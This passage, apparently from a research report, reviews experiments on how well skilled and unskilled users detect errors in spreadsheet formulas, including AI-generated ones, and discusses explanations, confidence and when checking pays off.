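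Programming skill was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. General knowledge also helped elsewhere. One participant checking a list of the most profitable Bollywood films noticed that it included *Jurassic World*, which is a Hollywood film.

Participants' backgrounds influenced where they looked. Some who had worked with large datasets went straight to the tables, while two of the software engineers preferred the code. Several participants who didn't know Python could follow it by translating each step into a language they knew, such as the database language SQL. Gu and colleagues concluded that it helps to know the common operations, such as filtering, merging and counting, even in another language. Many spreadsheet users know these operations from the menus, which may help them judge a formula once they know what it does.

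The study shows how people check, but it does not give a success rate for each level of skill. The participants were probably more careful than usual, because the researchers had told them that the answers might be wrong and had included an error in the practice task to make them wary.

### Formulas beyond the user's reading level

Before AI assistants, people who wrote their own formulas could usually read them, at least on the day they wrote them. The main exceptions were formulas they had copied from a colleague or a web forum. An assistant can give anyone a formula that uses functions they have never seen. For the average order, it might have written:

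=AVERAGE(FILTER(C2:C200,(A2:A200="North")*(B2:B200="Q1")))

This formula is correct. Each comparison gives TRUE or FALSE, which Excel treats as 1 or 0 when it multiplies them, so the product is 1 only for rows where both comparisons are true. FILTER keeps the amounts from those rows, and AVERAGE averages them.

If the asterisk were replaced with a plus sign, FILTER would wrongly keep every order that came from the North or from the first quarter, because the sum is above zero if either comparison is true. A reader could easily take the plus sign to mean "and" and approve the wrong version. The faulty SUMIFS formula is easier to read than this correct one, so users can't treat difficulty as a sign of error.

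The most extreme case is code in a language that the user doesn't know. In *TweakIt*, Lau, Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues (2021) gave 14 people who used Excel every day pieces of Python code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The participants had to adapt the code to transform data in a spreadsheet. All of them did some programming at work, but 13 had little or no experience of Python. Although people had written the code, the participants were in much the same position as a user whose AI assistant returns unfamiliar code.

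Each participant had 20 minutes for three tasks with a basic tool, which ran all the code and showed the final output. They had another 20 minutes for three tasks with TweakIt, which showed the output of any part of the code they clicked on. Four participants completed no tasks. Overall, participants completed 15 of 42 tasks with the basic tool and 13 of 42 with TweakIt, a difference that was not statistically significant.

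Yet nine of the 14 said that TweakIt was more useful for understanding the code. One person completed fewer tasks with it but still felt "blind" without it. The previews may have given people a false sense of understanding. Or people may have understood more but been unable to make the changes, since editing code takes more knowledge than reading it. Participants often had a sensible plan and then got a bracket or a column name wrong. The results fit either explanation, because the study measured finished tasks and opinions but did not test comprehension separately.

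*Excel vs. Python*, a web article about AI and non-expert programmers, cites the experiment as evidence that they find it exceedingly difficult to make any sense of unfamiliar code. That overstates the result for the participants, who completed a third of the tasks, but it may be about right for people with less experience. In pilot sessions, people who had never programmed could not edit the code within the time limit, so the researchers recruited only people who had programmed before.

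Without previews, 11 of the 14 participants looked for function names that seemed relevant to the task. This is a reasonable way to choose code, but it works poorly for checking code because a wrong formula can contain all the right names, as the average-order formula does.

Unlike Lau's participants, today's users can ask the assistant to make the change, but they still have to recognise that a change is needed and describe it.

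### What a plain-language explanation can leave out

If users can't read a formula, the assistant can explain it to them. Whether this closes the gap depends on what the explanation describes. Here are two explanations that an assistant might give of the faulty formula:

- "This calculates the average order in the North region for the first quarter."
- "This adds up the North's first-quarter orders and divides the total by the number of North orders in all quarters."

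The first explanation repeats the manager's request, so she will find that the two match, but it misdescribes the formula. The second describes the formula accurately, and she could use it to spot the formula's error without knowing what SUMIFS means.

An assistant can produce the first kind because it has both the request and the formula when it writes the explanation. If it misinterpreted the request, the formula and the explanation can contain the same mistake. Pasting the formula into a new chat without the request would prevent the model from copying the manager's words, but the model might still infer from "North", "Q1" and a division that the formula calculates an average.

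A plan has a similar limitation, since the agent writes it before any formula exists. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes the prototype behind the plan mode in Excel's Copilot. The researchers limited plans to seven one-sentence steps and instructed the agent to leave out low-level details of how it would carry them out. Such a plan is easy to read and can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task. But "Calculate the average first-quarter order for the North" would be a good step in such a plan, and the agent could still write the faulty formula after it.

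The second kind of explanation is possible if the wording comes from the formula itself. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a system that does this for Python. They argue that when a language model summarizes code freely, the summary can hide small departures from the request. Their system instead translates the code into English mostly by fixed rules, so that the description keeps the details of the calculation.

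Two experienced programmers examined the bugs in code by two AI models to see how much such descriptions reveal. They judged that a reader could recognise 156 of 191 bugs by DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 169 of 203 by Claude Opus 4.7, from the description alone. In most of these cases, the reader would need only the faulty line and a few lines around it. However, the programmers already had the error messages and test results when they judged the bugs. By their count, the description usually contains the evidence of a bug, but an end user who doesn't know there is one could still miss it.

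In a trial, eight programmers and non-programmers used this system and three others. They rated this one highest for helping them understand the code and find problems. The system also pointed them to suspicious lines and asked questions about those lines, so the high ratings were not due to the descriptions alone.

There is less evidence for spreadsheets. According to Gu and colleagues, *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) found that describing code in consistent, systematic sentences improved users' understanding of the model that wrote it. That result covered a limited set of operations. Understanding the model should help people write better requests, but it is not the same as noticing that a particular formula is wrong.

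Even an accurate description can be hard to judge. To spot most of the bugs that Yuan and colleagues' descriptions did not reveal, a reader had to know how a particular Python function behaves. Similarly, in a spreadsheet, "Finds the price by approximate match" accurately describes the MATCH formula that gave O'Beirne a wrong price, but it helps only a reader who knows that this kind of match needs a sorted list.

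An AI's explanations also make it harder to tell whether a user has understood a formula. Sabouri and colleagues measured understanding by asking people to explain what a spreadsheet agent had done and why. Someone who has read the agent's summary might be able to repeat much of it without looking at any formulas.

An accurate explanation would tell the sales manager what the functions mean, which she can't work out herself. She would still have to compare the explanation with her request and notice that "in all quarters" doesn't belong. A tool that broke the formula into steps could also help her by showing the total of 5,000 and the count separately. In December she would see a count of 40 and might know that the North never had that many orders in one quarter. In April she would see a count of 12 and would find the error only if she knew that the right count was 10.

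## How well skilled and unskilled users find errors

The sales manager example is invented, so it can't show how often real users would notice such an error. To measure that, researchers put errors into a spreadsheet and ask people to look for them. Because the researchers know where these seeded errors are, they can calculate a detection rate, the share of the errors that a checker finds. Some calculate a correction rate, which counts only the errors that the checker also fixes.

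The experiments described here supply most of the measured evidence on whether spreadsheet skill helps users find wrong formulas, and their results conflict. They date from 1993 to 2008 and used errors that imitate mistakes people make.

### Forty-two errors in three sheets

Bishop and McDaid made the most detailed comparison in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2007). They asked 13 professionals and 34 students to correct a workbook with three sheets: a payroll, a list of office expenses and a five-year projection. The professionals, who all used spreadsheets at work, were eight accountants, two financial analysts, two software developers and an actuary. The students were in the second year of an accounting and finance course.

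The workbook contained 42 errors. Eight were data entry errors, such as a number entered as text. Four broke company rules in the instructions, for example by paying overtime to an ineligible employee. Four were clerical errors such as misspellings. The other 26 were in formulas. According to *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Spreadsheet Debugging Performance?* (2010), a later paper that builds on the experiment, nine of these were logic errors, seven referred to a wrong cell, seven to a wrong range, and three to a wrong place on another sheet.

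| Kind of error | Number in the workbook | Professionals corrected | Students corrected | Howe and Simkin's students found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% | 54% |
| Rule violation | 4 | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Clerical | 4 | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% | 67% |

On average, the professionals left about 12 errors in the workbook and the students about 18. The professionals were also faster, taking 28 minutes to the students' 36.

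The same researchers tested these differences in a second paper, *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008). The professionals' lead was statistically significant for formula errors and rule violations, but not for data entry or clerical errors. If the two groups were equally good with formulas, a lead of 16 points would turn up by chance about three times in 10,000. That probability implies a true lead of about 7 to 25 points. Another test, which does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve, put the chance at about 90 in 10,000.

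The professionals and students worked under different conditions. The professionals received the workbook by email and had no time limit, so they could choose a quiet time to work. The students did the task in a 60-minute class. Most of them probably had enough time, but some may have been less interested in finding errors than the professionals, who had agreed to take part.

The last column of the table comes from an earlier experiment by Howe and Simkin (2006), who gave 228 students a nearly identical workbook. Their overall rate of 67% is puzzling because it is higher than three of the four rates above it. That is possible only if data entry errors made up a large share of the total, and Bishop and McDaid's version had just eight. The two teams may have classified the errors differently. If so, the 54% for formula errors is not comparable with the 63% and 79% beside it.

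Howe and Simkin also looked for factors that predict who finds errors. They found none that was significant for particular types of error, according to *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008). But all 228 participants were students, whose spreadsheet skill may have varied too little for any effect to show.

### Looking at more cells

Bishop and McDaid built a recorder into the workbook that logged which cells each person selected or changed, and when. They counted a cell as inspected if the person selected it for more than 0.3 seconds or changed it. Among the 44 people with usable records, the share of cells inspected accounted for 64% of the variation in errors corrected (R² = 0.64).

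Part of the link between inspecting cells and correcting errors comes from how the researchers defined inspection. They counted every changed cell as inspected, and nobody can correct a cell without changing it. This overlap makes the link weaker evidence that inspecting more cells improves checking. The two people with the lowest scores also strengthened the link, since R² in the second paper's version of the analysis was 0.62 with them and 0.50 without them.

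Bishop and McDaid then tested whether making people look at more cells would help. They wrote a tool that highlighted every cell the user had not yet inspected, and gave it to eight software development students while another eight worked without it. The students with the tool inspected 90% of the cells and the others 64%, yet both groups corrected 63% of the formula errors. A cell could count as inspected after only a third of a second, which is far too little time to judge a formula. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

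The recordings also show that both groups paid most attention to totals and less to formulas that return text. When a row or column held a series of similar formulas, people tended to check the first one and skip many of the rest, and the students did this more than the professionals.

Someone who checks only the first cell of each row in the projection sheet will miss two errors. One row multiplies each year's payroll cost by a growth rate, but the cell for the fifth year contains the typed-in number 235600. The formulas in another row compare a ratio with 1.04 to test whether expenses have grown by more than 4%. The last formula uses 104 instead, so it would give "No" even if expenses grew a hundredfold.

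### Noticing an error and repairing it

On one formula the students did better than the professionals. It was meant to show whether office expenses were over a limit:

=IF(F10+F18>7000,"Exceeds Limit","Within Limit")

IF returns the first text when the condition is true and the second when it is false. Instructions on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000, so the formula would wrongly flag expenses of 20,000. About 58% of the students corrected the number, but only 38% of the professionals did.

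Nearly all the professionals visited the cell exactly twice, and nobody made the right correction on the second visit. Those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds there the first time, and those who didn't spent slightly less. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they did not look closely at the number. That is plausible, but the sample was small. Only five of the 13 professionals (38%) corrected the error, and they would have been ahead as a group if three more had noticed the missing zero.

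Another formula was supposed to bring the yearly office expenses from one sheet into another:

| Formula in the workbook | Correct formula |
|---|---|
| ='Office Expenses'!F10*4 | ='Office Expenses'!F18 |

The formula in the workbook contains two mistakes. It refers to the wrong cell, and it multiplies by four to convert a quarterly figure to a yearly one, but the figures on the other sheet are already yearly. Five of the 13 professionals (38%) corrected the formula. Six (46%) noticed that something was wrong but repaired it incorrectly, and four of them changed the cell reference but left the multiplication in place. If the true yearly figure was 10,000, their version would show 40,000.

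For this formula, 85% of the professionals noticed the error but 38% corrected it. Only 12% of the students corrected it, and the paper does not report how many noticed it. Bishop and McDaid partly blame Excel, because users had to leave the formula they were checking to look at a cell on another sheet.

The 79% and 63% figures for formula errors are correction rates, so both groups may have noticed more errors than they corrected. A partly corrected formula might even be more dangerous than an untouched one, because its user now believes the error has been fixed.

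People can also introduce new errors when they change a spreadsheet. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment by Teo and Tan in which 70 people built a spreadsheet and later changed some of its inputs to answer "what if" questions. Only 13 corrected any of their earlier errors in the second exercise, and the total number of errors went up.

### When spreadsheet experts did no better

Bishop and McDaid's main result conflicts with an older experiment, reported in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993). To separate the effects of knowing accounting from those of knowing spreadsheets, Galletta and colleagues asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 business students to check six small spreadsheets, each with up to two errors.

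The researchers used two kinds of errors. Domain errors come from misunderstanding the subject, such as not knowing how to calculate depreciation, the loss in value of equipment over time. Device errors come from misusing the spreadsheet, such as putting the wrong cell reference into a depreciation formula.

The participants found only about 55% of the errors, although the researchers described them as simple and conspicuous. The accountants did better than the students on accounting errors, but spreadsheet experts found no more of the formula errors than novices did. Only spreadsheet expertise made participants faster, and those with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the least time.

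Later researchers have summarised these results differently, although the experts clearly had no advantage in finding formula errors. Powell and colleagues wrote that expertise in both accounting and spreadsheets contributed to success. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, wrote that experienced spreadsheet users did not find more errors than inexperienced ones. Galletta and colleagues reported that both kinds of expertise contributed to the "error-finding rate", but if this rate takes speed into account, a faster checker could have a higher rate without finding more errors.

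In a second experiment, published in the winter of 1996–97, Galletta and other colleagues showed some participants the formulas and others only the numbers. Those who saw the formulas found no more errors, which is even harder to reconcile with the idea that finding errors depends on skill in reading formulas. Participants who checked a printout found more errors than those who checked on screen, but they took longer.

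Perhaps the participants had access to the formulas but judged the spreadsheet mainly by its numbers. Gu and colleagues' participants usually started with the procedure, but they had a plain-language explanation as well as the code.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Bishop and McDaid think the two results differ because Galletta's team relied on people to rate their own spreadsheet expertise. If some self-declared experts were no better than the novices, a real difference between experts and novices would have been hard to see. Bishop and McDaid knew from the start that their professionals worked with spreadsheets.

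However, people can have experience with spreadsheets without knowing how to check them. In *Spreadsheet Knowledge: An Exploratory Study*, people with more experience and training knew more about the program's features but no more about quality assurance, which includes testing. Klobas and McGill, in *Spreadsheet Knowledge: Measuring What User Developers Know*, describe a direct test of spreadsheet knowledge and report on its reliability, but neither experiment used such a test.

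Domain knowledge could have helped the professionals too. Bishop and McDaid gave this little weight because the workbook was simple and the students were studying accounting, but a second-year student has seen far fewer payrolls than a working accountant. The professionals' largest lead, 20 points, was on rule violations. A person can find these without reading any formulas, by checking who is eligible for overtime and looking for anyone else who received it. So part of the professionals' advantage may have come from care or from familiarity with payrolls. However, greater care should also have helped with data entry errors, where they led by only five points.

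Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected more errors than the students even though they worked faster, so extra time does not explain their better results. People who check faster usually find fewer errors. In a software study that Panko cites, inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, but in only 0.6% when they read 200.

Speed might explain why Galletta's experts did not do better, though. Even a slow checker can get through all six of the small spreadsheets, so a fast one has no advantage. In a larger workbook, a fast checker can cover more cells. This would reconcile the two results, but Bishop and McDaid's students finished well within the hour on average, and the students who inspected more cells with the highlighting tool did not correct more formulas.

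The difficulty of the errors also matters, and it may matter more than the user's skill. Bishop and McDaid's students corrected the wrong limit 58% of the time and the reference to another sheet 12% of the time, a difference of 46 points. The professionals' lead on formula errors overall was 16 points. *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (Teo and Lee-Partridge, 2001) also found that detection depended on the error's type and prominence. Two studies that use different errors can therefore reach different conclusions about skill even if both are right.

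The simplest explanation is that Galletta's experiment was too small to reveal the advantage. Each participant had at most 12 errors to find, only some of them in formulas, while each participant in Bishop and McDaid's experiment had 26 formula errors to find. With fewer errors to find, each person's score depends more on luck, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the experts had no advantage.

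On balance, Bishop and McDaid's study is the better evidence about formulas. It had more formula errors per person, and the researchers knew more about their participants' jobs. But it compares working professionals with students, and the two groups differ in age, business experience and reasons for taking part as well as in spreadsheet skill. The sixteen-point gap between them is the combined effect of all these differences.

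### Telling people what to look for

If skilled users find more errors because they know which mistakes are common, a list of common mistakes might help less skilled users. Results for clerical errors offer some evidence for this. Howe and Simkin told their students that the workbook might contain spelling errors, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid's students corrected 11%. The professionals corrected 17%, but most of them considered such errors irrelevant, so these low rates may depend more on which errors people thought worth correcting than on which they could see.

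A more direct test had mixed results. In *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users ...?*, Purser and Chadwick (2008) put a spreadsheet with seven errors on the web. It calculated the cost of building a wall, so checking it required no specialist knowledge. Twelve professionals and 26 students took part in the first round. In the second, seven professionals and nine students checked another spreadsheet using a classification of error types.

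The professionals found 48% of the errors without the classification and 41% with it. The overall figures hide two opposite changes:

| Kind of error | Without the classification (12 professionals) | With the classification (7 professionals) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 63%, or 30 of 48 chances | 43%, or 12 of 28 chances |
| Qualitative | 28%, or 10 of 36 chances | 38%, or 8 of 21 chances |

Quantitative errors make a number wrong now, while qualitative errors, such as an hourly rate typed into a payroll formula, mostly cause trouble later. Purser and Chadwick concluded that knowing the types helps people find qualitative errors. But people had only 21 chances to find one, and with two fewer successes the rate would have been about the same as before. The fall in the detection rate for quantitative errors is based on somewhat larger numbers. It may mean that the classification distracted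 people from simpler checks, or only that the second spreadsheet was harder.

Purser and Chadwick also found that people with more years of Excel experience found more errors, with the increase starting after four to five years. They discarded all replies that reported no errors, because several people said they had given up when they saw how much work the task was. Excluding these replies makes the detection rates too high. If beginners gave up more often than experienced users, it also hides part of the difference between the two groups.

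The paper's figures for weekly Excel use are too unreliable to quote as a measure of skill. Its table gives 3.5 hours for the professionals and 15.3 for the students, but according to the text, the professionals used Excel more than four times as much as the students. The table's two columns are probably swapped. The comparison by years of experience does not depend on the weekly figures.

Practice seems more promising than a list. Teo and Lee-Partridge found that people got better at finding spreadsheet errors with practice. According to Powell and colleagues, the gain was greater for errors of logic and omission than for slips such as mistyped numbers. They also note that the great majority of laboratory studies did not train participants to look for errors. The detection rates in those studies are therefore for untrained people, and good training might raise them.

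### Three checkers instead of one

A group of unskilled checkers can do better than one skilled person. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students check a spreadsheet with eight errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then checked the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, and the groups found 83%.

During discussion, the groups found only errors that at least one member had already found alone, and one group missed an error that a member had reported earlier. The whole gain came from combining three lists, which people could do without a meeting.

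Bishop and McDaid calculated how groups of three would perform by taking every possible group of three from their 34 students and counting the errors that at least one member had corrected. The average was 81%, close to Panko's result and higher than the 72% that a professional achieved alone on the same workbook. However, three students would need about 108 minutes in total, compared with 28 for the professional.

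Groups of three correct fewer errors than they would if their members' successes were independent, because some errors are much harder than others and people tend to miss the same ones. With independent successes, if each student had a 58% chance of correcting any given error, the chance that at least one of the three would correct it would be 1 − 0.42³, or 93%.

Of the two formulas described earlier, 58% of the students corrected the one with the wrong limit, so three students together would have a 93% chance of correcting it. Only 12% corrected the one with the reference to another sheet, so three together would have a chance of 1 − 0.88³, or 32%. That is nearly three times one student's chance, but the group would still leave the error in place about two times out of three.

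Panko found that working in groups helped most with the types of error that were hardest to find. However, all his participants were students, so his experiment does not show whether a group should include someone with more skill. One professional had a 38% chance of finding the error involving a reference to another sheet, which was better than the chance for three students. For the hardest errors, adding an expert may help more than adding two novices.

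### From human slips to generated formulas

None of these experiments compared skilled and unskilled users on errors made by an AI, and Gu and colleagues did not report success rates by skill. The 16-point lead therefore reflects how well people correct human-style errors, and it can be applied to generated formulas only by analogy.

The analogy is good in one respect. Like the participants, anyone who opens a workbook that an agent has just filled in is checking a spreadsheet they did not build. The AI user also has an advantage, because they wrote the request and know what they wanted.

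But the participants also knew there were errors to find, and Bishop and McDaid's workbook had 42 in three small sheets. Someone who has found five errors in ten minutes has good reason to keep looking, while a user checking a generated workbook may find nothing wrong in the first ten minutes and stop. Detection rates are therefore probably lower in everyday use than in the experiments.

The difference between skilled and unskilled users might be larger outside experiments, where researchers ask everyone to check for errors. In the Dartmouth survey, more experienced users were far more likely to say they always tested their models. If these habits carry over to AI-generated workbooks, many unskilled users will miss errors they could have found by checking.

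People and models make some of the same errors, but a model is less likely than a tired clerk to mistype a number and more likely to apply a misunderstanding consistently. Several of the seeded errors break a pattern, like the typed-in 235600 at the end of a row of formulas, so a checker can find them by comparing neighbouring cells. If an agent writes one wrong formula and copies it across the row, the formulas will be consistent and comparing cells won't expose the mistake.

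This could change which habits are useful. Checking only the first cell of a row is unlikely to catch a slip in the last one, but it is enough to expose a formula that is wrong across the whole row, if the user can read the formula. A misread request is more like Galletta's domain errors, because the formula may correctly answer a different question. Accountants were better at finding domain errors, which suggests that knowing the subject may help more than knowing spreadsheets when the request has been misread.

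Repairing an error may now take less skill than it did in 2007. A professional who noticed that something was wrong with the reference to another sheet could ask an assistant to correct it. But four of the six professionals who got the repair wrong had understood only half of the problem. If they told an assistant to change the cell reference, it might leave the multiplication by four, or it might detect that mistake too. None of these studies tested which is more likely.

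The workbooks in these experiments were small and tidy, and Bishop and McDaid acknowledged that their findings might not apply to large, badly structured ones. They believed experts would still do better than novices there, but expected people's ways of checking to vary more. The business workbooks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* average almost 12 sheets, four times as many as Bishop and McDaid's. At the professionals' pace of about nine minutes a sheet, checking one would take nearly two hours.

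## Confidence and the decision to check

In the error-finding experiments, researchers told everyone to check, so the results show what people can find when they look. At work, users decide whether to check a generated formula. Skilled users may accept a formula without reading it, even when they could find the error in a minute, and people who can barely read formulas may study it for half an hour. The decision depends partly on skill, but also on how likely an error seems, how much harm it could do and how much effort checking would take.

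### When a check is worth the trouble

On average, a check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the user's estimate of the chance that the formula is wrong, and *d* is the user's detection rate. *L* is the loss the error would cause, and *C* is what the user gives up to check, mostly time. The left side is therefore the loss the user can expect the check to prevent, assuming that anyone who finds the error also fixes it.

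Suppose an error would cost £500 and users' time is worth £30 an hour. A check takes a skilled user five minutes and a novice twenty. These numbers are illustrative, since measured detection rates vary greatly with the kind of error.

| User | Believed chance of error | Detection rate | Expected saving | Cost of the check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 2% | 80% | £8.00 | £2.50 | Yes |
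| Novice | 2% | 30% | £3.00 | £10.00 | No |
| Skilled, after good experience | 0.5% | 80% | £2.00 | £2.50 | No |

The novice is sensible not to check, because checking would take a long time and probably miss the error. The last row shows the skilled user after a long run of correct formulas. She can still find 80% of errors, but she now expects so few that checking no longer seems worth the five minutes it takes.

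If the true error rate is still 2%, this is a mistake that costs her £5.50 per formula on average. Out of 1,000 formulas, 20 would be wrong, and she would find about 16 if she checked every formula. If she checks none, all 20 stay in her workbooks, as they would in the novice's.

A run of good results is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. If an assistant gets 2% of formulas wrong, the chance that 50 in a row are correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Users also count errors they don't notice as successes. At that error rate, a novice who checked every formula but found only 30% of the errors would see a mistake in 0.6% of formulas, and might conclude that the assistant was much more reliable than it is.

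The decision to check also depends on who bears the loss. If the skilled user would lose only £100 of the £500 and a client would lose the rest, her expected saving from checking at a 2% chance of error falls to £1.60. She then has no financial reason to check, although the check is still worth £8 to her and the client combined.

Few people do this calculation before they accept a formula. But if the inequality is roughly right, people should check more when checking gets easier or when more is at stake, and researchers can test that.

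### Evidence that effort affects checking

The most direct test used mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar cost-benefit account and ran five studies with 731 people. They measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepted.

Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. It was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path to it highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so this second group could check the suggestion by following the path instead of solving the maze.

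In the first study, people who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in either size, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. In later studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check and when they earned more money for a correct answer.

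These results are stronger evidence than opinions about checking because they show what people did. The participants had good reason to expect errors, since the AI had been wrong in a fifth of the practice mazes, but some still accepted wrong suggestions when checking was hard work.

Skill affects the effort of checking much more in spreadsheets than in mazes, though. Anyone can see that a path goes through a wall, but many users would not recognise the missing condition in the sales manager's formula even if the assistant highlighted the right part. The researchers also tried to keep trust out of the experiment by withholding the AI's accuracy and giving no feedback after the practice rounds, so the studies cannot show how a long run of correct answers changes people's behaviour.

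### How confident people are in their own spreadsheets

People who build spreadsheets by hand tend to greatly underestimate the chance of an error. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, nine highly experienced developers each built three spreadsheets from written problems. 63% of the spreadsheets had errors, and every developer made at least one. Yet on average the developers said they were "quite confident" that their work was accurate.

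Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, notes that "quite confident" was four on a five-point scale and may mean only moderate confidence, so he asked people for a probability instead. Thirty-five students, working alone, each built a two-year income forecast for a company and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. The average estimate was 18%, but 86% of the students had made an error.

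The students found it hard to apply this result to themselves. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that when the researchers discussed the experiment in class and asked who thought they were among the 14% with a correct spreadsheet, well over half the students raised their hands.

In a second experiment, Panko had 55 students each build two spreadsheets. He warned 28 of them that 80% of earlier students had got one task wrong and 40% had got the other wrong. Before they started, the warned students put their own chance of error at 56% on average, while the others put theirs at 37%. Seven of the 28 warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27.

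This suggests that doubt can improve people's work, but the evidence is weak. If the warning had no effect, a lead that large would still occur about 4% of the time. The warning's effect on the students' estimates also faded somewhat. After they built the spreadsheets, the two groups' estimates were 43% and 31%, which was no longer a statistically significant difference. An AI company could give a similar warning about generated formulas, but it would first need to measure how often simple formulas are wrong.

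Experience alone does not seem to cure overconfidence. Panko concludes from research in other fields that experts judge their own accuracy well only when they get regular, detailed feedback. Expert bridge players, who analyse each hand afterwards, are good at judging their chances, while blackjack dealers, who see many hands but have no need to analyse them, are no better at it than anyone else. Spreadsheet users rarely test their work, so they have little chance to learn how often they are wrong.

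Catching a few mistakes may even make people more confident. In the second experiment, the students' average estimate of their chance of error fell from 49% before they built the spreadsheets to 38% afterwards. Panko had predicted this, reasoning that people who find and fix some errors feel they have dealt with the problem.

People also underestimate how small risks add up in large workbooks. Panko's students estimated, on average, a 12.5% chance of an error in any single cell. If errors in different cells were independent, a spreadsheet with 42 formula cells would then have a 99.6% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.875⁴²). The students' estimates for whole spreadsheets were far lower.

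Panko also cites a 1996 study by Reithel and colleagues, who asked people how accurate various spreadsheets seemed. Participants had the most confidence in the long, neatly formatted ones, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors. If users react the same way to an agent's workbooks, they will be most confident in the ones that take the longest to check.

All these people were judging spreadsheets written by humans, mostly their own. Users might be more suspicious of an AI's formula because they didn't write it, or less suspicious because they think a computer is better at formulas than they are.

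### Judging work done with an AI

In a more recent experiment, people judged their own AI-assisted work, though on logic problems rather than spreadsheets. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT. Participants had to send it at least one message per problem, and afterwards estimated how many they had answered correctly. A second study, with 452 people, included a group without AI and offered a small payment for accurate estimates.

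| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 |

In the second study, people overestimated their scores by almost four points whether or not they used ChatGPT. The AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. In the first study, AI users seemed more overconfident than people without AI, but that comparison relied on a group from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

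People's confidence in an individual answer may matter more to whether they check it. Participants in the first study rated their confidence from 0 to 100, averaging 82 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. Someone who checked only the answers that felt doubtful would therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI higher in a questionnaire overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so this self-rating accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the data do not show that knowledge causes overconfidence. People who rate themselves generously on one question may do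 the same on another, a weakness of self-reported AI literacy that Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge.

They also asked participants how they had used the chatbot, and classed 59% of those in the first study as having high trust, which typically meant pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Aalto University says most users rarely sent more than one message per question. However, the first study's logs contain 11,944 messages, an average of 2.4 per problem, so some people must have sent considerably more.

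People also sometimes underestimate how well they will do. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test, and the average prediction was too low in every group. The group without AI beat their predictions by an average of 0.93 questions, and the group with only an AI assistant by 0.53. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Whether people are too confident may depend on the task and on when researchers ask them.

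Confidence in one's ability to check is a separate matter. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's problem-solving over three rounds and found that their confidence in verifying answers fell as their use of AI rose. The study does not establish that one caused the other. In terms of the inequality, people who doubt that they could find an error have less reason to look for one, even if they suspect there is one.

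### Frequent use and technical understanding

Trust also differs between people who use an AI often and people who think they know how it works. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, most of them in computer science, to rate their trust from one to five.

| Students | Number | Average trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
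| Use it more than once a week | 75 | 3.43 |
| Use it about once a week or less | 40 | 2.85 |
| Say they understand language models | 46 | 3.06 |
| Say they don't, or are unsure | 69 | 3.35 |

The difference in trust by frequency of use is fairly clear, but we don't know what causes it. Bouyzourn and Birch point out that good results may lead people to trust ChatGPT more, or people who already trust it may use it more. The difference by understanding is smaller and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). Studying computer science made no significant difference to overall trust.

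Students who claimed more understanding tended to have less trust, whereas Fernandes's participants who claimed more understanding tended to overestimate more. These results are compatible because a person can distrust ChatGPT in general and still be too sure of the answers they have just accepted from it. Neither study tested what people actually knew about language models.

Interviews with four of the students show how experience can raise or lower trust. One postgraduate had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information but stopped when he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. A computer science undergraduate trusted it for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug." That reasoning is sound when a failure is obvious, but not when a spreadsheet contains a silent error that the user doesn't notice.

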